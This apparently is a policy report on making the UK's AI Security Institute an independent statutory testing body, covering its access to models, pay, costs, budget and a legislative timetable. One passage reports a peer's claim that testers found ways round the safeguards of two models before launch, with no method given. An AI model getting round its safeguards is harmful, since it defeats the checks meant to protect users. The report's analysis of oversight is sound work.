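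The main argument against changing the institute is that it could damage developers' trust. Developers currently give it things that a law would be unlikely to list, such as half-finished safeguards and frank conversations with the engineers who built them. If the institute could punish a company for what it found, the company would send lawyers to those conversations, provide only what the law required as late as it was allowed to, and stop volunteering the faults it was worried about. The institute might then learn less about each model, even if it got access to more of them.

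In 2024 some developers did not give the access they had promised, which supports the usual reply that relying on goodwill has already failed. The events of September 2026 are weaker evidence, because Anthropic seems to have been following the US government's wishes rather than avoiding a test. A British regulator would have had the same problem with the White House.

A better reply is that voluntary testing penalises the companies that take part, because they risk delay and bad publicity that a rival can avoid by refusing. A legal duty would apply to both. Some companies might welcome it. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs were worried about the pace of development and had said that intervention was needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". But companies that want regulation in general can still resist a particular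 rule, so this support may be weaker than it sounds.

A testing body can have a right to examine models without the power to punish developers or keep models off the market. Much of the dispute comes from treating these as a single thing called regulation. Air accident investigators can seize wreckage and require witnesses to answer questions, but they do not assign blame, and regulating airlines is left to the Civil Aviation Authority. Pilots have less reason to hide a mistake from investigators because investigators can't take away their licences.

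An AI testing body could follow the same division. A minister or the courts would enforce its right to the models and to basic information about them. If Parliament wanted dangerous releases blocked, it could give that power to a separate regulator, which would read the testers' reports. Companies would still worry about what the regulator might do with a bad report, so they would probably be less candid with the testers. They should still be more candid than if the testers imposed the penalties themselves, and sharing anything beyond the legal minimum could remain voluntary.

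The government has not committed itself. Narayan told Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 28 September he called testing "good but clearly insufficient", though he was arguing for stronger defences, not stronger testers. On 12 October, the day after the news from Washington, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But when Burnham set out his principles on 30 November, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

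In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created the first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The institute has the expertise and far more staff than the original four inspectors, but it has no legal right of access to models, whereas the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

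Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could partly get round the problem by relying less on seeing models early. It could help British companies become trusted testers, set the standards for testing AI in essential services, and act as an honest broker between countries because neither AI superpower created it. This work would continue if access stopped again, and some of it would suit an independent body well. But ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model could do to the electricity grid, so it makes sense as insurance against losing access, not as a replacement for access.

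## Keeping speed, staff and money outside a department

A testing body that took months to hire a researcher or buy computing time would be little use, however independent it was. The institute has been fast by government standards, mostly because it had special permissions and prime ministers took an interest in it. It is reasonable to worry that a separate body would be slower. It could keep most of the permissions and wouldn't need some of them, but a prime minister's interest would be much harder to secure through legislation.

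### What made the institute fast

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the original taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The institute's first director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, so he presumably knew whom to contact when another part of government was slow. The computing power also came partly through Downing Street, whose data science team worked with the taskforce to get its researchers started, according to the progress report *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

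The government modelled these arrangements on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. It promised the AI taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Delegated authority is permission to make decisions, especially about spending, without asking higher up each time. The Vaccine Taskforce was a unit in the business department, but its chair, Kate Bingham, reported to the prime minister, and a small panel of ministers could approve its contracts quickly. The taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

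The Vaccine Taskforce is a good precedent for speed but a poor one for permanence. The government wound it up in 2022 and divided its work between other parts of government. Bingham complained to MPs that much of what it had built was gone. Its authority came from an emergency and from a prime minister who badly needed a vaccine, and no law required the government to keep it afterwards.

Burnham's government cited the same model in July 2026 for its new AI Taskforce. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institute moved into the same office, but the announcement gave it no reporting line of its own. Its directors can still get the prime minister's attention, as their November letter showed.

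Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told the think tank CEPA that the institute succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Most directorates have few of these, so the institute can't have got them by being a directorate.

### Hiring and pay

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later he had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), in which he left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". The institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times's lower figure probably excluded non-technical staff.

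The law on civil service recruitment was an obstacle. Top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which enforces the law, can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 it began trialling "class approvals" with the institute. These let the institute hire a small number of people for agreed types of role, as long as it gave them technical and behavioural interviews and reported on how it used the approvals. The trial went well enough for the Commission to expand it and offer the same approach to other organisations.

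Exceptions are temporary, however. Stuart (2024), who heads the Commission, told departments that initial approval covers up to two years. Hiring probably still takes longer than a week. Applicants for a research job in June 2026 could expect up to six stages, from a CV review to an interview with senior leaders. The Commission's account does not give an average time.

The advert for that job, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, also sets out what technical staff earn.

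| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 |

The institute uses the allowance to pay specialists far more than their civil service grade would normally allow. Staff can spend it as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary. At level 7, the contribution is about £20,700 a year, about half what it would be on the full salary.

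Total pay at each level was the same in an April 2025 advert reposted by the jobs site Jobijoba. Base salaries rose between the two adverts, but allowances fell by the same amount. Anyone who stayed at the top of a band therefore got no pay rise in more than a year, apart from a slightly larger pension contribution.

AI companies pay much more. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. The institute's top technical salary is £145,000 (about $195,000), so even a $2 million package would be worth about ten times as much. Most engineers at AI companies don't get offers like that, but no public body could match the multimillion-dollar offers, which matter most. Computer Weekly reported that Hogarth's team wrote in 2023 that it couldn't compete on compensation but could "compete on mission".

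The institute's job adverts offer "direct lines to No. 10" and access to models before release. A separate body could not promise as much influence at No. 10, but it could offer researchers a legal right to publish awkward findings, which some might value more.

A department can also pay well above its usual rates to hire someone it badly wants. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two leaders, whom it described as equals. It offered the director £100,000 to £162,500, in line with the pay for another director's job reported in Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*. The advert for the other post, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000.

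Independence doesn't guarantee higher pay, either. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a research charity outside any department, advertised research posts that summer at about £45,500 to £58,500 and a more senior post at £96,000 to £115,000. These jobs aren't directly comparable with those at the AI Security Institute, but a separate body needs both the money and the permission to pay more.

### What would change outside a department

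Arm's-length bodies have less control over their spending than the name suggests. The Treasury's rules on public money usually apply to them, including the rule that novel or contentious spending needs Treasury consent. So do Cabinet Office controls on spending such as consultancy, property, technology and large contracts. Moving the testing body out of its department would therefore ease some problems and worsen others.

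By default, **pay approval** would change little. The Treasury's guidance on senior pay covers most arm's-length bodies and for years required the chief secretary's approval for salaries of £150,000 or more. That may be why the technical scale stops at £145,000. A new body would also have to justify its technical allowances, possibly to officials who had never wanted them.

Parliament has given some bodies much more freedom. The Financial Conduct Authority raises its money from the firms it regulates and sets its own staff's pay. But many of the controls on other bodies are in government guidance, not law, so ministers can relax them without an Act and tighten them again later. An Act that let the testing body set technical pay within its budget would therefore be better than a minister's concession.

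**Recruitment** would become easier if the body employed its own staff and they weren't civil servants. It would no longer need the Commission's exceptions, and it wouldn't have to follow the civil service's nationality rules. According to its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute can already hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its other staff must meet those rules. Even for the chief research officer, hiring someone who didn't meet them could take longer, according to the advert.

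A body that copied the OBR exactly would lose this benefit, because the OBR's staff are civil servants. It could still ask for exceptions, which are also available outside ministers' own departments. The Civil Service Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists secondments to the Serious Fraud Office, a non-ministerial department, and the appointment of a former civil servant at the UK Health Security Agency, an executive agency. A body outside the civil service should still have to hire on merit, because a reputation for giving jobs to friends would damage it quickly.

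**Procurement** would stay much the same, because the Procurement Act 2023 covers most public bodies. Parliament excluded ARIA and the intelligence agencies, and a similar exemption would let a testing body buy specialist help faster. But the body would often be buying computing power from companies that also build frontier models or invest in their developers, so it should have to publish those contracts even if it didn't have to run a full competition for them. Copying ARIA's exclusion from the Freedom of Information Act would be a bad idea, because a testing body needs outsiders to trust it.

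A separate body could also need an extra layer of approval. Suppose its sponsor let it sign contracts worth up to £10 million without approval, and it needed £15 million of computing power. Its staff would have to convince their own board, then the sponsor, and perhaps the Treasury. A higher limit in the framework document would avoid most of this delay, and is worth negotiating before the body exists.

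**Computing power** need not be a problem. Hogarth writes in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the taskforce helped to set up Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Researchers outside government use it too, so leaving a department wouldn't shut the testers out. They might lose priority when a minister wanted the machine for something else, but a guaranteed share would prevent that. Tests on models that stay on developers' computers would be unaffected.

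Security clearance would take as long as it does now. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten, whoever the employer is. This makes it hard to put a newly arrived American researcher on secret work.

A separate body would lose most in its access to classified information. It could sign agreements with the intelligence agencies and rent secure rooms, but Cabinet Office officials also learn things in meetings and conversations that nobody would think to invite an outside body to. Seconded staff would help. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ's director was on the institute's advisory board in 2024. These relationships could survive a change in the institute's legal form, though people would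 have to work harder to maintain them.

### The cost of running a separate body

A separate body would have to pay for services that a directorate shares with its department, and the table illustrates the cost. Apart from the OBR's budget, the figures are assumptions, not published costs. They assume neither body shares services with its sponsor and the institute spends £100 million a year. They also assume the institute's information security costs ten times as much as the smaller body's, because it has to protect working attack methods and developers' secrets.

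| Yearly cost | Body of the OBR's size | Body of the institute's size |
|---|---|---|
| Board and its secretary | £0.2 million | £0.3 million |
| Finance staff and accounts | £0.3 million | £0.8 million |
| Internal and external audit | £0.1 million | £0.2 million |
| Legal advice | £0.2 million | £1.0 million |
| Information security | £0.4 million | £4.0 million |
| Total | £1.2 million | £6.3 million |
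| Yearly budget | £6.4 million | £100 million |
| Share of budget | 19% | 6% |

The OBR keeps its costs down by buying services from the Treasury. On these assumptions, the institute is large enough to afford independence, but this conclusion depends heavily on its budget. If it spent only £50 million a year, the same overheads would take up about 13% of that.

Not all of the £6.3 million would be new spending, because the institute already has a security team. If it already pays for half the information security in the table, the extra cost is £4.3 million. That would pay for about 30 researchers at £140,000 each, roughly the cost of employing someone in the middle of level 5, including pension and national insurance.

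The demands on the leaders' time may be a more serious drawback. One of them would become the accounting officer, personally responsible to Parliament for the body's spending, and would have to answer to a board and sign the accounts. The body could save some effort by buying payroll and property services from the Cabinet Office. It should control its own test records and publishing system, but have specialists run them, since the OBR's website failed partly for lack of specialists.

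### Who argues for the budget

In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years. Ministers ask for more than they expect to get, and the chief secretary to the Treasury tries to give them less. Most arm's-length bodies take no part in these negotiations. Their sponsor department includes their needs in its own bid, then decides how much of its settlement to pass on. The body must persuade its sponsor at both stages, and it relies on the sponsor's minister to persuade the Treasury in between.

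The institute has been lucky to have the support of prime ministers from both main parties and of Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Ministers can take credit for its successes because it is inside the Cabinet Office, so they have a reason to fight for its budget. They would have less reason to fight for a separate body, especially one that had just undermined a government announcement.

A minister could cut the testing budget just to save money, without being vindictive. If the department had to save £20 million, the minister could take a fifth of a £100 million testing budget and leave their own programmes untouched. Much of the harm would be invisible at first, because the public rarely notices when a test isn't run.

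The Environment Agency, a statutory body that monitors pollution in England, lost more than half of its government grant for environmental protection during the 2010s, and it monitored less. Most public bodies had cuts in those years, so this wasn't necessarily a punishment, but the agency's statutory status didn't protect its funding.

The OBR is a poor guide to funding a body outside a department, because its sponsor, the Treasury, runs the spending review. The National Audit Office is a better one. A commission of MPs puts its budget to the Commons, so it doesn't need a minister to argue for it, and it spends roughly as much as the institute is assumed to spend in this report. But the NAO can point to savings for the taxpayer that far exceed its cost, whereas a testing body would be asking for money to prevent disasters that might never have happened. MPs might find that less persuasive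 when public money is tight.

A compulsory levy on developers would keep the body's funding out of spending reviews. It would be better than accepting gifts, which developers could withdraw after a bad report. But a few companies would pay nearly all of the levy, and if one left the British market the body would lose a large part of its income. People abroad might also question the testers' independence from the companies that paid for them.

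If the money has to come through a department, the security minister would be a better sponsor than a minister whose main job is to promote AI. The security minister would have to explain a successful AI-assisted attack and would want warning of one, while a minister promoting AI would have mixed feelings about a body that finds fault with it. The body would still need a budget fixed for at least three years and the right to publish its own bid before the spending review ended. If the minister then asked the Treasury for less, MPs could see the difference and demand an explanation while there was still time to change the amount.

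## Making the change

The strongest protections for an AI testing body need an Act of Parliament. Ministers have twice promised one for an AI unit, first for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and then for the institute, but Parliament has passed neither.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began work in 2018, advising the government on how to govern the use of data and AI. Legally it was an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose civil servants staffed it. In the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing after a trial period, and called this the best way to secure its long-term credibility. Most respondents to the government's consultation supported both the statutory footing and the trial period, which would show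 what the centre could usefully do.

The plan was reasonable, but it left the decision to whoever was in office when the trial ended, and it depended on finding "legislative space", meaning time in Parliament. Meanwhile, the centre got two protections that didn't require legislation. The government would reply to the centre's main recommendations within six months, and the secretary of state would lay its annual report before Parliament.

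In September 2021 John Whittingdale, then minister for media and data, abandoned the plan for a law. He said the centre's main job would now be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice, and that its existing status was "adequate" for that (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). A unit that carries out ministers' policy doesn't need independence from them, but ministers had chosen to give the centre that job. The same statement ended the centre's separate reporting to Parliament, one of the protections that had stood in for the promised law.

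In 2023 the new DSIT fully absorbed the centre, then disbanded the centre's advisory board without announcing it. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes DSIT's explanation that the members had fixed terms and that it now drew on a wider range of experts. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the centre had its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government "weren't invested" in its work. DSIT renamed the centre in February 2024, and DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* already described it as a directorate.

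The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), a blog post of 22 January, announced that the unit was closing and that other DSIT teams would take over its work. Nine days earlier, the government had promised to make the AI Safety Institute, another part of DSIT, a statutory body.

An Act would probably have kept the annual report going and made ministers defend the centre's closure to MPs, but it could not have made them interested in the centre's work. One of the centre's most developed projects was a standard for disclosing which algorithms public bodies use, and a former board member said that central government had not adopted it widely. Ministers' neglect seems to have done at least as much damage as the lack of an Act. The institute has the opposite problem, because ministers value it highly and so have less reason to give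 up control of it.

### The promise to the institute

By September 2024 the press was reporting that DSIT planned a bill to turn developers' voluntary safety commitments into law and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute brought together people from industry, universities and campaign groups to respond, and published their joint paper on 12 September.

The paper supported independence for the institute, with "operational freedom and limited political control", but no powers to regulate. The institute would develop tests and standards, and share what it learned with regulators and the public. It would not have to evaluate every model itself, because private assessors could do much of the routine work. It would also have to be more open about its funding and spending. The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as the example to avoid.

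It also told the government not to rush the bill, and to publish a wider strategy for AI law alongside it. This was good advice about rules for developers, since nobody yet knew how to write them. It was less helpful to the institute, because the centre had also lost its law through waiting. The paper could have suggested a separate bill for the institute.

Peter Kyle made the promise publicly at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. He said arm's-length status would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the newspaper's report, reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The Financial Times reported that MPs would get the bill in the current parliament, which can last until 2029, but Tech Monitor reported that they would get it in the session then under way, which ended in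 spring 2026. The promise is either late or broken, depending on which report is right.

Kyle repeated the commitment to lawmakers in December, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. The UK government then wrote in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body", and promised to consult on legislation in spring 2025. Days later it told the Commons science committee that the consultation would appear shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

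The bill was delayed almost at once. Observers had expected it by the end of 2024, but by March 2025 they expected it in the summer "if at all", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). As the title suggests, the government probably wanted to align with the US, where President Trump had returned to office in January and opposed new rules for AI companies. Nobody seems to have objected to the part of the bill about the institute.

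In June Kyle delayed the bill by at least another year so that he could replace it with a broader one that also covered copyright (Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*). Musicians, publishers and film-makers were then fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission. Making the institute independent now had to wait until that unrelated dispute ended. When Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out.

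By then ministers had stopped repeating the promise. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords a similar answer in October. A peer told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, and that the company had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or stop such launches, but the minister again pointed to the regulators.

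All three questions were about giving the institute power over companies. Kyle had also promised it independence from ministers, but a minister could refuse the powers without having to explain what had happened to that promise. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session, did not include an AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). In September The Guardian reported that plans for a law on testing had lapsed.

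No minister appears to have explained publicly why independence for the institute was dropped. The review of arm's-length bodies that began in April 2025 probably contributed, since it made creating another one awkward. The institute was also doing well without a law, so making it independent never became urgent. Both of these are guesses, but the delays to the rest of the bill are well documented and would have been a sufficient reason by themselves.

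### The position in December 2026

Burnham's ministers have not revived the promise. Kanishka Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train the necessary models. A lawyer quoted in the same article thought he was overstating the law, since a developer who copies without a licence mainly risks being sued. The argument is in any case irrelevant to testing, because most of the models the institute tests come from abroad.

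Narayan sounded more open to legislation in his speech of 12 October, but his promise to legislate where necessary did not commit him to any particular bill. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the measures announced that day included changes to existing law and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that international principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes G20 countries will agree these principles, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at a summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to act sooner. There is no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

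Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason on 6 December. He told the BBC that a law to slow down frontier AI would be "counterproductive" if it made Britain lose access to the best models (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Losing access is a serious worry after the events of September.

Both reasons are about rules for AI companies. An Act that stopped ministers from directing the institute's findings would place no obligations on companies and would not need the G20's agreement. Developers might be warier of a body with a duty to publish, but the White House would have little reason to object to how Britain organises its own testers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants legal powers of access, which could go in a separate bill. If ministers had put independence in its own bill in 2024, the institute might be independent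 by now.

A clause on the institute's independence might be outside the scope of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament but is mainly about protecting networks and essential services. Adding the clause there might save time, but MPs would give it much less attention than they would give a separate bill.

### Two timetables

The OBR became a statutory body in less than a year. The interim team started in May 2010, the government introduced a bill in October, and Parliament passed it the following March. The chancellor wanted the law and ran the department that would lose control of the forecasts, so nobody else in government had much reason to delay it. The government was also new and had a majority.

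The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch took much longer. Ministers set it up inside the National Health Service, and it began work in April 2017. It investigated serious failures in patients' care to learn from them, without blaming anyone. Its model was air accident investigation, and its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had run the Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

The government published a draft bill for the health investigators within months, but it had to resolve a difficulty over confidentiality. Doctors and nurses speak more freely if investigators keep what they say confidential, while bereaved families want to know everything. A finished bill reached Parliament in October 2019 but fell when an election was called a few weeks later. The pandemic followed, and the provisions became law as part of the much larger Health and Care Act 2022. The statutory body opened in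 October 2023 under a slightly different name.

The table applies both timetables to the institute. It assumes that the government commits itself in January 2027, and counts from the month each earlier body started work.

| Stage | OBR | Health investigators | Institute at the OBR's pace | Institute at the health investigators' pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2010 | April 2017 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
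| Bill introduced | October 2010 | October 2019 | June 2027 | July 2029 |
| Act passed | March 2011 | April 2022 | November 2027 | January 2032 |
| Statutory body opens | April 2011 | October 2023 | December 2027 | July 2033 |

An AI testing body probably could not be set up as quickly as the OBR, which was tiny and held few secrets. The OBR's legislation did not have to deal with intelligence material or developers' trade secrets. The health investigators' pace would be too slow, because the bill would arrive just as this parliament ran out of time, with the next general election due by August 2029.

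ARIA may be the best guide, since it is also a science body with unusual freedoms. Its bill reached Parliament in March 2021 and became law in February 2022, and the organisation was up and running in January 2023, 22 months after the bill was introduced. If Burnham waited for his G20 summit and introduced a bill in December 2027, the same pace would produce an Act by the end of 2028 but no working body until October 2029, after the election. Many Acts take effect only when a minister chooses, so a new government could leave this one unused. The Act should therefore set a date on which it takes effect automatically.

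In July 2025, only 21 months after the health investigators' statutory body opened, the government announced plans to merge it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes. Ministers need another Act to do this, which delays the merger and means Parliament must debate it. But hospital staff may be less frank with investigators who belong to the regulator. If Parliament later created an AI regulator, a minister could likewise propose merging an AI testing body into it to save money.

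The health investigators' experience is also somewhat encouraging. They had no legal powers to demand evidence until 2023, but they published investigations for six years without them. The institute can likewise keep testing while it waits for a law, and ministers can improve its position in the meantime.

### What ministers could do without an Act

The simplest step would be a publication deadline. The minister could write the institute's directors a public letter telling them to publish a summary of their findings within ten working days of a model's release, unless a named official recorded a security reason for delay. A later minister could withdraw the letter in a day, but the public would see the withdrawal. A minister could also leave the letter in place and quietly encourage officials to find security reasons for delay. The public would then at least see that a summary was late, provided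 that the institute also kept a public register of its tests.

The Cabinet Office could also publish a framework document. These normally cover arm's-length bodies, but a department can write one for its own directorate, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation worked under published terms of reference. The document should name the person who signs off test results. It should let ministers choose which risks the institute examines, but not its methods, scores or wording. The centre's terms were weaker on this point, because its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state.

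A minister could rewrite the document at any time. The document could include a promise to give 28 days' notice of any change, as the law requires for changes to the guidance in the OBR's charter, but a minister could break that promise.

**Hearings before appointments** have a good precedent at the OBR. The Treasury Committee questioned Robert Chote, the OBR's first permanent chair, and approved him in September 2010, six months before the Act gave it a veto. The chancellor had promised to respect its decision. Narayan could make the same promise about the institute's chair and vice-chair. Such a promise would fit the directors less well, because they are civil servants who must be recruited under civil service rules. The government and the Commons would first have to agree which committee holds the hearings, because the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office but the committee that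 follows it most closely shadows the business department.

Unless the law requires a select committee's consent to an appointment, a minister can ignore the committee's objection. In 2016 the Education Committee refused to endorse Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools. Nicky Morgan, then education secretary, appointed her anyway, though she had to justify the decision in public.

An **outside review** is the most durable of these steps, because a later minister could decline to commission another one but people would still remember the first. It could also establish whether the institute has ever shelved a finding for a bad reason, which nobody outside government can tell at present. A reviewer with security clearance could compare the records of every test with what the institute published, and report how many findings remained secret and why. The case for a new body would be weaker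 if every secret was justified, but if some weren't, ministers would find it hard to argue against an Act.

Ministers could go further and make the institute an executive agency, which also would not need an Act. But its leaders would spend months on a reorganisation that an Act might soon force them to repeat, so the change makes sense only if the government has ruled out legislation for several years.

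All of these steps depend on goodwill, and a single written statement was enough to end the centre's annual report to Parliament. The steps are still worth taking because they would make interference more visible and would show MPs which rules work before Parliament has to write them into law.

### The order of the steps

When the government broke up DSIT in July 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko warned that any reorganisation takes 12 months, which in AI is "equivalent to three generations" of frontier models (Computer Weekly). If he is right, the institute will still be settling into the Cabinet Office in the summer of 2027. Moving the staff should therefore come last, after the steps that can be taken without moving anyone.

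The publication deadline and the register could start in January 2027. They need little more than a letter and a web page, and once they exist, the later steps are harder to abandon unnoticed. The outside review could begin at the same time and report by the summer. The framework document could follow in the spring, once the institute knows whether ten working days is realistic. The hearings can begin when the chair or vice-chair next changes.

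The institute should also use this period to revise its agreements with developers so that they cover any successor body. Otherwise, every company could renegotiate access, or quietly drop it, when the institute changed its legal form. Its agreements with the intelligence agencies and its partners abroad need the same revision.

A short bill based on the review could follow in the second half of 2027. The government would need the usual approvals first, so officials should write the business case while the review is under way. Once MPs have approved the bill in principle, ministers could nominate a chair and a small board. The chair and board could set up the payroll, accounts and secure computers while the testers carried on in the Cabinet Office. If ministers preferred a protected unit inside the department, most of this preparation would be unnecessary.

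The staff should then transfer together, with the same pay, pensions and clearances. Moving them in batches would leave two half-staffed teams. Even a smooth transfer could lead some people to consider other jobs. If 15 of 100 technical staff left and each took four months to replace, the institute would lose 60 months of staff time. Guaranteeing pay and pensions before the bill is published would probably prevent some of those departures.

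The Act could let the new body's chair choose the transfer date within a six-month window, so that it doesn't fall in a week when a major developer is about to release a model. The testers should keep using their old computers until the new ones have handled at least one complete test, from receiving a model to publishing the result.
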